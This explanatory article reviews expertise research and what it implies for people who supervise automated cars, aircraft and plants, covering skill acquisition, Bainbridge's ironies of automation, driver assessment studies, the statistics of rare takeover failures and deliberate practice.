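# Expertise research and the reliability of people who supervise automated systems

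## Background: expertise, practice and the job of supervising automation

Expertise research is a branch of psychology that studies how people become highly skilled and what skilled people can do that beginners cannot. Its classic subjects are chess players, musicians, typists and athletes. The findings are also relevant to supervisors, meaning drivers, pilots and plant operators who watch an automated system do work that people once did by hand and who must step in when it fails. Supervisors need skills that people normally acquire by doing the work, but automation leaves them less of it to do.

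*The Cambridge Handbook of Expertise and Expert Performance* is the field's standard reference work. The 42 chapters of its second edition (2018) cover sixteen major domains, along with general questions such as ageing and differences in brain activity. Most of the domains are fields like medicine, music, writing and chess, but one chapter reviews transportation, especially driving and how experience and training affect people's ability to perceive hazards. K. Anders Ericsson, a psychologist at Florida State University, edited the first edition in 2006 with Neil Charness, Robert Hoffman and Paul Feltovich.

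### Reputation and performance

In *An Introduction to the Second Edition of The Cambridge Handbook of Expertise*, Ericsson distinguishes two meanings of "expert". People are experts in a social sense if their peers regard them as experts or if they have worked in a field for a long time (researchers often used ten years as the mark). Expert performance is a narrower term for reproducibly superior results on tasks that represent the field.

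Experts' reputations often don't match their performance. In *The Influence of Experience and Deliberate Practice*, a chapter of the first edition, Ericsson (2006) gives several examples. Clinical psychologists with longer training and more experience do not treat patients more successfully. Wine experts who cannot see the label are only slightly better than regular wine drinkers at describing wines and telling them apart. General physicians even become less accurate at diagnosing heart sounds and X-rays as time passes after their formal training.

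To avoid relying on reputation, researchers use representative tasks, which are standardised tests that capture what a job demands. In chess, the experimenter shows every player the same positions from unpublished games between masters and asks for the best move. Typists all copy the same text for a fixed time. Musicians record a piece and then try to repeat their own performance exactly, which experts do with much less variation. There is good reason to think the chess task is valid, because the ability to choose the best move correlates more closely with a player's rating and tournament results than any other known measure.

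An equivalent test for driving would put every driver in the same simulator, behind the same lorry, and have the lorry stop. Very few drivers take such a test. They can usually show only their years on the road, which are evidence of experience rather than expertise. Unlike psychotherapists and wine tasters, drivers tend to find out at once when they make a gross mistake. But ordinary driving involves few emergencies, so even twenty years of it may include very little practice at handling them.

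### How a skill becomes automatic

The most widely used account of how people learn a skill, proposed by the psychologists Paul Fitts and Michael Posner in 1967, divides the process into three phases. Learning to drive is one example.

In the cognitive phase, a beginner tries to understand what the activity requires and to avoid gross mistakes. A learner driver has to think about the pedals, the mirrors and the steering wheel one after another, and cannot easily hold a conversation. With more experience, the learner enters the associative phase, in which noticeable mistakes become rare, movements become smoother, and performing acceptably takes less concentration. In the autonomous phase, the learner performs the skill quickly, with minimal effort and little attention, which psychologists call automaticity. According to Ericsson, people often reach an acceptable level in everyday activities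 such as typing, tennis and driving in less than 50 hours.

When a skill becomes automatic, people lose some control over how they carry it out and find it hard to make intentional changes. Their performance also plateaus, and more of the same experience doesn't improve it further.

The approach to the plateau has a characteristic shape. In 1869 Francis Galton had already observed that training brings rapid gains at first and smaller and smaller ones later. Psychologists later gave the pattern a formula, the power law of practice:

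T(N) = T(1) × N^(−b)

Here T(N) is the time a person takes to do a task on the Nth attempt, T(1) is the time on the first attempt, and b is a positive number that sets the rate of learning. If a routine takes 10 seconds the first time and b is 0.3, the tenth attempt takes about 5 seconds, the hundredth about 2.5 and the thousandth about 1.3. Each halving takes ten times as many attempts as the one before. The law fits averages over many learners well, though psychologists disagree about whether a single learner's curve follows a power function or an exponential one. The formula has no term for time away from the task, so it leaves out the period that matters most for a supervisor.

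Some people do get past the plateau. *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance* (Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Romer, 1993) attributes this to deliberate practice, which is designed to improve a particular weakness through repetition and feedback. For example, a violinist might spend an hour on four difficult bars with a teacher watching. Routine repetition, such as driving to work, does not count. Researchers still argue over how much of expert performance deliberate practice explains, and the review *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* sets out the case against the theory. According to Ericsson, top performers actively work against automaticity by building more complex mental representations of what they are doing. This lets them keep the control that other people give up when a skill becomes automatic.

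Most drivers do not need to do this for ordinary purposes. The typical supervisor of an automated car therefore starts with acceptable driving skills that nobody has tried to improve since the driving test.

### Patterns, mental models and situation awareness

Besides moving more smoothly, experts see more in a situation than beginners do. The best-known evidence comes from chess. In the early 1970s William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a chess position for a few moments and asked them to rebuild it from memory. Grandmasters could reproduce almost the whole board, some 24 to 26 pieces, while novices managed about four. When the experimenters placed the pieces at random, the grandmasters recalled only five to seven, and their advantage nearly vanished.

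So the masters did not have better memories in general. Chase and Simon concluded that masters saw the board as a few familiar groups of pieces, or chunks, and that a master must have learned about 50,000 such patterns. In their theory, recognising a pattern also brings a suitable move to mind. Ericsson cautions that the link between remembering positions and playing well is much more complex than this, but researchers have reproduced the basic finding in many other fields. An experienced driver who sees a ball roll out between parked cars and brakes in case a child follows is using the same kind of knowledge.

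That sort of anticipation also requires a mental model, a person's working understanding of how a system behaves and what it will do next. In *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (1984), Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tried to make the idea measurable by treating knowledge as a reduction in uncertainty. Suppose a system can be in any of sixteen states. A person with no idea which one faces log₂ 16 = 4 bits of uncertainty. Someone who feels certain of a single state has 4 bits of knowledge. Someone who gives one state a probability of one half and two others a quarter each has 1.5 bits of uncertainty, and so 2.5 bits of knowledge.

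Nothing in this measure depends on whether the person is right. Sheridan therefore adds a second one, calibration, for how far a person's expectations match the truth (or match someone else's expectations). One version is the relative entropy

C = Σ q × log(q / p)

where p is the probability the person gives to each state, q is the true probability, and the sum runs over all the states. C is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they diverge. If the person gives a probability of zero to something that can in fact happen, C becomes infinite. Sheridan points out that this is as it should be, because someone who starts from zero and updates by the rules of probability will never come to believe the thing, whatever the evidence. A driver who is sure that the car always brakes for stationary vehicles has a great deal of knowledge in Sheridan's sense and very poor calibration.

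A mental model is general knowledge of a system, whereas situation awareness is knowledge of the present moment. Situation awareness involves perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what follows. The term became common largely through the engineer Mica Endsley, who wrote the chapter on it in the Handbook's second edition. A driver who has been looking at a phone for two minutes can have an excellent mental model of motorway traffic but no situation awareness.

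### Supervisory control and Levels 2 and 3

Engineers call the supervisor's job supervisory control. In manual control, a person reads the displays, works the controls and sees the effect. In supervisory control, as Sheridan defines it, a computer stands between the person and the process. The computer runs an inner loop, measuring and adjusting the process. The person runs an outer loop around the computer, giving it commands and watching the results.

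Sheridan divides the supervisor's work into six functions. The supervisor plans, teaches the computer by giving it commands, monitors it as it carries them out, and discovers when it fails or finishes. In an emergency, the supervisor intervenes by taking over manually or reprogramming the computer. Finally, the supervisor learns from what happened. For the driver of a partly automated car, planning and teaching are easy because they consist of choosing a route and setting a speed. Monitoring, discovering a failure and intervening are hard.

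How much of this work a driver must do depends on the level of automation. The usual definitions come from SAE International, the main standards body for vehicle engineers. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (a car that can drive itself wherever a typically skilled person could). At Levels 2 and 3 the system steers and brakes, but a person must be ready to take over.

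At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed, but it can recognise and respond to only some of the objects and events on the road, so the driver has to watch for the rest and supervise the system constantly. At Level 3 the system performs the entire driving task, but only in the conditions it was designed for, such as slow stop-and-go traffic on a motorway. The person in the driver's seat need not watch the road, but must be ready to respond when the system issues a request to intervene, and must also react to obvious faults that may trigger no request, such as a broken suspension part. The system has to issue its request early enough for an appropriate response, though the definition does not specify a number of seconds.

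In SAE International's vocabulary, only the Level 2 driver "supervises". But the Level 3 driver still has to intervene, and so is a supervisor in Sheridan's broader sense. The levels describe the roles that designers intended, not what people actually do, so a Level 2 driver who has stopped watching the road is still the driver by definition.

Level 2 is far more common than Level 3, and in Europe the gap is growing. According to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026), BMW is dropping its Level 3 system from the revised 7 Series this year, and analysts expect Mercedes-Benz to do the same with the S-Class and EQS. Level 3 is expensive, works only on some roads and in some weather, and makes the manufacturer liable while it is active. Carmakers are instead selling advanced Level 2 systems, which leave responsibility with the driver even when they allow hands-free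 driving. China is moving towards Level 3. According to People's Daily's *China makes significant progress toward commercial application of autonomous driving*, its industry ministry approved two models for public roads in December 2025, with a top speed of 80 km/h in Beijing and 50 km/h in Chongqing. Drivers of these cars may look away briefly but may not leave the seat or close their eyes for long. Volkswagen has begun Level 3 tests in Hefei and aims to deliver cars in 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*).

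### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic account of what can go wrong with this arrangement, is older than any of these cars. It takes most of its examples from chemical and power plants and some from the flight deck. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote it four years after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, when managers, designers and regulators were calling for fallible operators to be removed from such systems.

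Bainbridge starts from the premise that designers who try to remove the operator never fully succeed. They automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, which can be an arbitrary collection of tasks. Typically, the operator still has to monitor the automatic system and, if something goes wrong, take over or call someone more experienced to do so. Taking over requires manual-control skill to keep the process stable and cognitive skill to diagnose the fault.

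Bainbridge argues that physical skills, including those used in manual control, deteriorate without use. Gain, which is the size of the correction a person makes for an error of a given size, and timing are particularly vulnerable. When experienced operators move a process to a new level, they make very few adjustments and the output moves smoothly to its target, whereas inexperienced operators make it oscillate around the target.

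Gain affects whether an operator's corrections shrink an error or make it grow. Suppose a temperature is 10 degrees too high, and at every step the operator makes a correction k times as large as the one needed. Each step multiplies the error by (1 − k). With k = 1, the error disappears in one step. With k = 1.5, the temperature ends up 5 degrees too low, then 2.5 degrees too high, and keeps swinging by smaller amounts until it settles. With k above 2, each swing is bigger than the last. If the operator responds to an out-of-date reading, much smaller corrections can cause swings.

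An operator who has only monitored for a long time may therefore be inexperienced again. Such an operator has to wait and see what each action does, rather than making the right move and trusting it. The feedback is hard to interpret, since a swinging temperature might mean that the plant is faulty or that the operator has overcorrected. Having to correct earlier corrections adds to the workload. A takeover also usually means that something is already wrong and calls for unusual actions, so the operator needs to be, as Bainbridge puts it, more skilled and less loaded than average.

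One of the two parts of cognitive skill in Bainbridge's argument is long-term knowledge of how the process behaves, which an operator needs in order to invent a response to a situation that no procedure covers. People retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often. They also acquire this kind of knowledge only by using it and seeing whether it works, so they retain little from classroom teaching without practical exercises. Bainbridge reports a concern that automated plants relied on the skills of their first monitors, who had previously run the plants by hand, and that later generations of operators would not have those skills.

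The other part is the operator's picture of what the process is doing right now, which is close to what researchers now call situation awareness. Bainbridge stresses that this picture consists of predictions and decisions the operator has already made and expects to need, rather than raw readings, and that it takes time to build up. Operators of manual plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over an automated plant in a hurry has no time to do this and must act on minimal information.

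Monitoring has its own difficulties. Bainbridge cites laboratory work showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. It is also odd to ask operators to check a computer that the company installed because it does the job better than they do. Bainbridge adds that work that is both very boring and very responsible is among the worst kinds of job. At one automated plant she knew of, managers had to be present during the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual.

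Operators get plenty of practice at controlling a process and thinking about it if the automated system raises alarms all day, but none if it almost never needs help. The rare takeover then falls to people who have not done the job for months or years. The most successful automated systems may therefore need the greatest investment in operator training. Bainbridge's remedies included regular practice, by hand or in a simulator, and automatic shutdown wherever a process can safely stop.

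About 1,800 scholarly works had cited Bainbridge's paper by late 2016, according to Barry Strauch's 2017 tribute, which borrows its title, *Ironies of Automation*. Strauch, who had retired from the US National Transportation Safety Board, judged the problems still unresolved and based much of his case on accidents in which automation played a part. Accidents can show that the failures Bainbridge described do occur, but they are a poor guide to how common those failures are, because nobody investigates the takeovers that go well.

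Bainbridge's paper is also more an argument than a set of measurements, and it gives no figure for how quickly gain and timing fade or how much practice would preserve them. Its premises fit some supervisors better than others. A driver who uses automation on the motorway and drives by hand in town still steers and brakes every day, while an operator whose plant runs itself may go a year without touching a control. Time pressure also varies, since only some processes can run on for several minutes while the operator thinks. Bainbridge herself expected the right solution to depend on factors such as how fast the process changes, how often the automation fails, how costly it is to shut down, and the qualities of the operator. Each job, and each person in it, therefore needs a separate answer to the question of under what conditions others can rely on the supervisor to notice that the automation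 has failed and to take over competently in the time available.

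## Listing the skills a supervisor needs and measuring them

Judging a supervisor has to start with a list of the separate skills the job requires, because "able to take over" is too vague to test. A supervisor who stops the car too late after the automation fails may have been looking elsewhere, seen the problem without understanding it, or understood it and pressed the pedal too gently. These failures look the same from outside the car, but each needs a different remedy.

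### Dividing up the job

A supervisor's skills can usefully be divided into watching, detecting, diagnosing, choosing and acting. Suppose a car is steering itself along a motorway and reaches road works where the old lane markings still show beside the new ones. Watching means looking at the road, the mirrors and the display often enough to spot trouble. Detecting means noticing that the car has started to follow the old line. Diagnosing means working out why, which matters because a car that has misread the markings may soon do so again, while one that was avoiding debris probably won't. Choosing means deciding whether to steer, brake, switch the system off or leave it alone. Acting means carrying out the decision promptly, with corrections of the right size.

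Watching and detecting maintain the supervisor's situation awareness, diagnosing draws on the mental model, and acting depends on manual-control skill. The parts do not always come in this order. A driver may brake first and work out the cause afterwards, and someone who recognises a pattern may go straight from detecting to acting. The division still helps examiners, because a test that covers only one or two parts can miss a serious weakness in the others.

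### Finding out what experts know

Manuals list the official steps of a job, but they rarely explain where an experienced person looks or what first makes them suspicious. Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods for drawing out this kind of knowledge.

Some analysts start by identifying skills from documents. For *The Racer's Mind*, Lappi (2018) collected 28 books on racing technique, about 4,800 pages published over nearly sixty years. He took descriptions of practice drills from the ten written by professional coaches, reasoning that a drill shows which ability the coach thinks needs work. The drills suggested that racing drivers rely on a large body of knowledge that lets them act ahead of time, whereas psychologists had usually treated steering as simply reacting to errors as they appear. Textbooks record only what coaches believe, however, and Lappi offers these conclusions as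 hypotheses for later experiments.

In a think-aloud protocol, people say what they are thinking while they do a task, and a researcher later sorts the transcript into themes. The method captures deliberate thoughts well but is worse at capturing skills that have become automatic, because people have little to report about them. Talking can also change how people do the task, especially if they start explaining themselves.

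Emergencies are too rare for researchers to wait for one to record, so they interview people about past critical incidents. The interviewer chooses one event, has the person tell it from beginning to end, and draws up a timeline. Then the two go back over each decision, and the interviewer asks what the person noticed first, what they expected to happen next, and what a beginner would have done. The psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues developed a well-known version of this interview in their work with fire commanders. The method's weakness is that people fill in gaps in their memory and make their decisions sound tidier than they were.

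### A list for a Level 3 driver in a traffic jam

The most direct attempt to list a Level 3 driver's skills is *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* (Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, 2026), which used the think-aloud method. Its participants were eight assessors from the CBR, the Dutch driving test organisation, who train new examiners and each drive more than 20,000 km a year. An ALKS is a Level 3 system that keeps the car in its lane and controls its speed. The simulated version worked only in traffic jams, at up to 60 km/h.

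Each assessor sat in the rear left seat of a converted Renault Espace, facing a screen with a live view of the road ahead. The steering wheel and pedals in front of them moved but did not control the car. Behind a partition, a professional driver drove the car through real traffic jams and imitated an ALKS whenever the display showed the system as active. An orange screen with a chime meant a non-urgent takeover request, and a red one meant an urgent request. An experimenter triggered the requests for motorcycles, road works, tunnels or a gap of more than five seconds to the car in front, and sometimes at random. The assessors responded by pressing two buttons on the wheel.

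The sessions averaged 73 minutes. In total, the assessors received 54 non-urgent and 34 urgent requests, and they took control 43 times without a request. The researchers used a language model to find themes in the transcripts and checked the quotations against the recordings. Three other models produced broadly similar themes.

When the assessors received a request to take over, they checked their mirrors and looked for the cause, and it bothered them if they couldn't find one. They also took over unprompted when the car left a large gap or held up other traffic. The instructions allowed them to look away from the road, but with few exceptions they kept watching it. The table sorts these findings and the researchers' proposed criteria for a driving test into the five parts of the job.

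| Part of the job | What the driver has to do | What an examiner could score |
|---|---|---|
| Watching | Keep track of the traffic and the free space around the car while the system drives | Mirror checks and glances at the road while the system is active |
| Detecting | Notice requests, changes of mode and situations the system may handle badly | Whether the driver notices each event, and how soon |
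| Diagnosing | Look for the reason behind a request, such as road works or a motorcycle | Whether the driver names the cause or at least searches for it |
| Choosing | Take over before an exit, or when the system is obstructing traffic | Whether the driver anticipates or waits for a request |
| Acting | Check all round, take control, confirm that the mode has changed, then steer and brake smoothly | The order of the checks, and the car's position and speed afterwards |

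Bazilinskyy and colleagues could not observe the steering and braking in the last row, because a takeover in their car meant pressing two buttons, after which the hidden driver drove. The study therefore provides no evidence about gain and timing, the parts of manual control that Bainbridge considered most vulnerable.

The assessors are also experts in the social sense, by profession and reputation, and nobody tested whether they handle takeovers better than other people do. They may have stayed alert partly because they had to keep talking, though one of them attributed staying alert to professional habit. Some of the voluntary takeovers reflect how two of the experimenters ran their sessions, often letting a situation such as a large gap get worse. The list is a well-informed opinion about what good supervision looks like, and the researchers call for trials with larger samples and ordinary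 drivers before anyone sets a pass mark.

### How an airline pilot's list differs

People in aviation have had much longer to write their list. Wickens and Dehais (2019), in *Expertise in Aviation*, give a pilot's four main tasks in their usual order of priority: aviate, navigate, communicate and manage systems. Aviating means keeping the aircraft flying at a suitable speed and angle. It takes a lot of practice because large aircraft respond after a delay and the controls interact. Banking to turn, for example, can also make the aircraft lose height and gain speed. Navigating means directing the aircraft to the right place at the right height and time. Communicating is mostly radio work with air traffic control, and managing systems covers fuel, power, engines and the automation itself.

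Wickens and Dehais also describe several skills that pilots need in all four tasks: situation awareness, decision making, crew coordination and task management. Task management includes switching often enough between tasks, resisting unimportant interruptions and remembering to return to unfinished work. In an airliner accident in the Florida Everglades, all three people on the flight deck had detected a possible landing gear fault and were busy diagnosing it, and none of them paid attention to the altitude.

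Level 3 automation lets a driver in a traffic jam watch a film or read email, and the driver's particular difficulty is returning to the road afterward. A test for drivers therefore has to include that return. An airline pilot at the controls is supposed to stay focused on the flight and, unlike the driver, has to coordinate with a crew and answer controllers, so a test for pilots has to include several demands at once.

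The two lists share a distinction that affects how to test the skills. According to Wickens and Dehais, people can make a skill fully automatic only if the same situation consistently calls for the same response. In calm air, a given movement of the stick produces nearly the same result every time. Deciding whether to turn back from bad weather always takes attention, because the decision depends on fuel, conditions at other airports and what the weather does next. Similarly, a red screen consistently calls for pressing the same two buttons, but a car that is behaving oddly doesn't consistently call for an override. An examiner can check the button press with a few repetitions, but needs many different situations to assess the override decision.

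### Why hours on the job mislead

Counting hours of experience is easier than testing these skills, but hours can be a misleading measure of expertise. *Expertise and Transportation* (Durso and Dattel, 2006), the transportation chapter in the first edition of the Handbook, uses driving as an example. A 35-year-old in Los Angeles who commutes an hour to work has driven for more than 10,000 hours, which some people treat as the threshold for expertise. By that standard, the United States has more expert drivers than experts of any other kind. That claim is much less convincing if an expert is someone who performs better than people with less experience.

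Experience does help at the start. A report on new drivers by TRL, a British transport research organisation, describes a sharp fall in collision risk over the first six months after the driving test and suggests that the first 1,000 miles may matter most. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that takes about 33 hours, which fits Ericsson's estimate that people reach an acceptable level in everyday skills in less than 50 hours. It is harder to credit the commuter's other 9,900 hours or so with further improvement.

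Duncan, Williams and Brown (1991), in *Components of driving skill*, examined the effect of those later hours. They used a car fitted with instruments to compare novices, ordinary experienced drivers and specially trained experts in normal traffic. The experienced drivers resembled the experts in handling the car, such as steering and the speed of manoeuvres, and the novices did worse. But in checking mirrors, braking in good time before a junction and keeping a safe distance on the motorway, the experienced drivers often did worst of all, and the novices sometimes resembled the experts.

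Duncan and colleagues suggest that feedback explains the difference. A driver who steers badly sees the car drift at once, but a driver who skips a mirror check nearly always does so without consequence, and once lessons end, nobody corrects the habit. Similarly, Wickens and Dehais cite a finding that pilots go on to land after 97% of unstabilised approaches (those where speed, height or descent rate is outside the set limits), usually without harm. A pilot who does this repeatedly gains plenty of experience, but mostly learns the wrong lesson, that continuing such an approach is safe.

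The study compared different drivers at one time and did not follow the same drivers over the years, so some of the gap may come from better or more recent teaching. Even so, it raises doubts about relying on experienced drivers as supervisors, because automation takes over much of the car handling, which experience does improve, and leaves the driver to watch and anticipate, which experience may not improve. Total hours are an imperfect guide for pilots too. In one study that Wickens and Dehais cite, recent flying was more closely related to good decisions about bad weather than total hours were.

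Supervisors' opinions of their own skill are no more reliable, so their confidence that they could take over is weak evidence that they can. Durso and Dattel report that most drivers rate themselves as above average, and that their ratings correlate weakly at best with an instructor's. In another study that Wickens and Dehais review, pilots who wrongly chose to fly on into bad weather rated their own skill and judgement more highly than those who turned back.

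Even real skill does not guarantee safe driving. Williams and O'Neill (1974), in *On-the-road driving records of licensed race drivers*, compared holders of a national competition licence in three American states with other drivers of the same age and sex. In every state, the racing drivers had more crashes per driver on public roads, and more speeding offences and other violations. According to Evans (2004), in *Driver behavior*, the racing drivers reported driving further, but this did not explain the whole difference. Racing may also attract people who already take risks. *Literature on driver training, motor sport, and crashes on public roads*, a later review, links motor sport with risky driving and speeding but reports that there are too few studies to draw reliable conclusions.

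Evans explains the result by distinguishing what drivers can do from what they choose to do. Ordinary driving is self-paced, so people can use extra skill to go faster or leave smaller gaps instead of to drive more safely. Skill seems to matter more when somebody else sets the pace. Bus and tram drivers in Helsinki had to keep to a schedule, and their scores on a series of performance tests correlated strongly with their crash rates.

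A takeover is closer to what a tram driver faces, because the supervisor does not choose when it happens or how difficult it is. This is a good reason to test supervisors' skills, even though racing drivers crash more. But the minutes before a takeover are self-paced, since the supervisor decides whether to watch the road or look at a phone. Skill tests measure what people can do at their best, not how they usually behave when nobody is scoring them.

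### Scoring performance on representative tasks

Lappi points out that racing round a track is close to an ideal representative task. A novice can do it, an expert still finds it demanding, and lap time gives an unambiguous score. Supervising an automated car has no equivalent measure, and most available tests cover only one or two parts of the job.

Hazard perception tests are the most widely used, and several countries include them in the driving test. The version in *The effects of orally ingested Delta-9-Tetrahydrocannabinol on drivers' hazard perception and risk-taking behaviours*, a study of medicinal cannabis users, has 30 clips of real traffic filmed from the driver's seat. In each clip, a situation develops that would require the driver to slow down or change course. The test-taker clicks on the other road user involved as early as possible, and the score is the average response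 time. TRL's *Validation of CGI hazard perception clips* gives four reasons why this skill suits a licensing test: examiners can measure it objectively, it improves with experience, people can learn it, and people who are better at it tend to have fewer collisions.

Hazard perception test results are modestly linked to collisions. *Can a video-based hazard perception test used for driver licensing predict crash involvement?* (Horswill, Hill and Wetton, 2015) studied new drivers in Queensland, Australia. Those who failed the test were 25% more likely to crash while driving during the following year, after allowing for age, sex and how much they drove (95% confidence interval 6% to 48%). Suppose that 40 in every 1,000 drivers who pass have a crash within a year. Among those who fail, the number would be about 50 in every 1,000, and could plausibly be anywhere from 42 to 59. A difference of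 this size is useful to a licensing authority with thousands of candidates, but it hardly helps someone decide whether to trust a particular driver.

Response times also mix up seeing a hazard with considering it serious enough to report. *A predictive hazard perception paradigm differentiates driving experience cross-culturally*, which compares British and Malaysian drivers, raises the concern that people who meet dangerous situations every day may become desensitised and respond late to hazards they have seen. An alternative is to black out the clip as the hazard begins to appear and ask what happens next. Wu, Sun and Gu (2021), in *Development and validity of a hazard prediction test for Chinese drivers*, built such a test from 36 clips and gave it to 54 novice and 47 experienced drivers. *A novel driving assessment combining hazard perception, hazard prediction and theory questions* used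 computer animation to compare the two formats on 60 learners and 60 experienced drivers, and both formats clearly separated the groups.

In either format, test takers are watching the screen and know that something is about to happen. The score therefore reflects how well they detect and anticipate events when fully attentive. It does not show whether they would still be watching after forty quiet minutes, or whether they could steer out of trouble.

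Cue-utilisation tests try to measure the knowledge behind detection. A cue is a feature that experience has connected with an outcome, such as brake lights three cars ahead that mean the queue is about to stop. Yuris, Wiggins and colleagues (2019), in *Higher cue utilization in driving supports improved driving performance and more effective visual search behaviors*, gave 71 psychology students an online test called EXPERTise 2.0, which infers how well a person uses such cues from their responses to driving scenes. The students then drove in a simulator with various hazards. They all had roughly the same amount of driving experience, so counting hours would not have distinguished them, but those with higher scores made fewer errors and had fewer collisions. How far this holds for older drivers, or for people supervising a machine, is an open question.

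The higher scorers also moved their eyes less and made fewer fixations. Wickens and Dehais, however, report that experienced pilots look at each instrument more briefly but more often, and the Dutch assessors wanted to see a full check all round the car. The number of glances is therefore a poor measure of how well someone is watching unless the examiner has decided beforehand what the person needs to look at and when.

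Neither kind of test involves controlling a vehicle. In a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Validating a novel set of driving scenarios and measures for assessing driving*, Verschoor (2022) tried to measure vehicle control directly, partly so that future cars could track whether their drivers' skills were fading. Sixteen inexperienced drivers, who had held a licence for less than three years, and thirteen experienced ones drove seven laps of an oval track in a Porsche simulator. The track had four bends of different tightness and, from the second lap on, two stretches where the lane narrowed from 3.6 to 2.2 metres, leaving 12 cm on either side of the car.

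Verschoor's skill measures included how much the car wandered within its lane, the share of time the driver held the wheel steady, and how far the first turn of the wheel into a bend was from the angle the bend required. None of them differed significantly between the experienced and inexperienced drivers. However, the experienced drivers drove faster on the straights and through the narrow stretches, and braked more abruptly before the two tightest bends. Their gaze also became more concentrated horizontally in the narrow stretches, although Verschoor had expected this of the inexperienced drivers.

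Verschoor gives the same explanation as Evans, that drivers choose their own speed and better drivers make the task harder for themselves by going faster. If so, a test of steering skill should hold speed constant. But the groups were also small, with 16 people in one and 13 in the other. At that size, a standard significance test has only about an even chance of detecting a difference of 0.8 standard deviations, which psychologists regard as large. The analysis also left out every bend where a driver ran off the road, eight in all, four in each group. That is reasonable for studying normal steering, but those moments matter most for a supervisor.

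Several of these tests rely on a flawed standard of validity. Verschoor counted a measure as valid if it separated experienced from inexperienced drivers, and researchers often judge hazard tests the same way. But Duncan and colleagues found that experience does not improve every driving skill and may make some worse. Novices might therefore score higher on a good test of mirror checking, and the test would fail by this standard. Crash records, like those in the Queensland study, are a better standard. For supervisors, the natural equivalent would be performance in takeover tests, and Verschoor suggests checking the steering and eye-movement measures against it.

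### How many faultless trials are enough

Even with a perfectly representative task, a short test reveals little about rare failures. Suppose a supervisor has some fixed probability p of missing a takeover, and that each trial is independent of the others. The probability of getting through n trials without a miss is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a faultless record, set this probability to 5% and solve for p:

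(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, gives the 95% upper bound on the miss rate. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

If a supervisor handles sixteen takeovers in a row without a mistake, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 17% on their miss rate (the approximation gives 19%). Someone who misses one takeover in six would still produce a faultless run of sixteen about one time in twenty. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 trials with no misses, or roughly 470 with one miss.

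A driving test is far too short for this. The Dutch assessors received a request about every six and a half minutes, which is far more often than a useful Level 3 system should need help. Even at that pace, three hundred requests would take 33 hours. Bazilinskyy and colleagues note that a Dutch driving exam lasts around 30 minutes, so it would include four or five requests. A candidate who handled all five correctly could still have a miss rate of up to 45%.

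Testing more people does not show how reliable any one of them is. If 300 drivers each face a single takeover and nobody misses it, the average miss rate in the population they represent is probably below 1%. But one driver in 200 in that population could still miss every takeover. Testing one person repeatedly does not solve this either, because the trials are not independent. Someone who has just handled ten takeovers is expecting the eleventh, and may do much better than after a month without one. The formula gives 300 such trials full weight, although they are weak evidence of how that person would handle the first takeover after a quiet month.

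Examiners can learn more from each trial if they record how close it came to failure as well as whether it failed. Suppose a driver's response times average 3 seconds with a standard deviation of 1 second, and a response after 6 seconds would be too late. If the times follow a bell curve, the driver will be too late about once in 740 trials. Response times usually have a longer tail on the slow side, though. With a lognormal distribution, a common choice for such data, the same average and standard deviation imply a failure about once in 90 trials. A few dozen measurements are enough to estimate the average and standard deviation, but they usually include too few very slow responses to show which distribution is right.

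## Training people who learn with automation already in place

Bainbridge reported a worry about later generations of operators, who would never have run their plant by hand. Drivers may be reaching that point, since someone can now start using a car that steers itself on the motorway the day after passing the test. Automation then reduces practice while the driver's skill is still forming, so training has to provide the practice that ordinary driving no longer does.

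### What practice has to contain

Ericsson (2020), in *Given that the detailed original criteria for deliberate practice have not changed*, lists five criteria for deliberate practice. The learner has a well-defined task with a clear goal, can perform it alone, gets immediate feedback that shows what to change, and repeats the same or a similar task. The fifth criterion is a teacher who chooses and guides the practice to suit that learner. Purposeful practice meets the first four criteria but lacks a teacher. Ericsson and Harwell (2019), in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, use "naïve practice" for simply doing the job.

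Suppose a new driver tends to jerk the wheel when taking over from the automation on a bend. An instructor could set up that takeover in a simulator, show the driver a trace of the steering straight afterwards, and run it again. Once the steering improves, the instructor changes the speed, the bend and the road surface, because a driver who rehearses a single scenario twenty times may learn only that scenario.

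An uneventful trip with the automation on has no particular goal and gives the driver hardly any feedback, and repetition alone doesn't make up for this. Ericsson and Harwell describe video recordings of children aged seven to nine practising music alone. The children could not recognise their mistakes, played the piece through a few times and barely improved. In another study they discuss, older professional pianists had practised alone for an average of 57,739 hours and young experts for 17,927, yet the older group did not play better. Much of their later practice had only maintained what they could already do.

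Even well-organised practice can fail if there is nothing to learn. Ericsson gives the example of a motivated Tarot student who has an experienced teacher and does all the assigned exercises, but is very unlikely to get better at predicting clients' futures.

### Whether the job teaches its own skills

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein set out when people can trust a practised person's intuition. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgements go wrong, while Klein had studied fire commanders whose intuitions were often right. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. Both accepted that intuition is recognition, of the kind chess masters rely on. Skilled intuition therefore needs a regular environment, with cues that reliably indicate what is going on, and enough opportunity to learn those cues.

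Kahneman and Klein would trust an experienced fire commander's hunch about a burning building more than an equally experienced stock trader's hunch about a share. The building probably gives some signs before it collapses, and the commander has seen many fires and imagined many more. Public information is unlikely to contain any cue that predicts the share's price, because the price would already reflect it.

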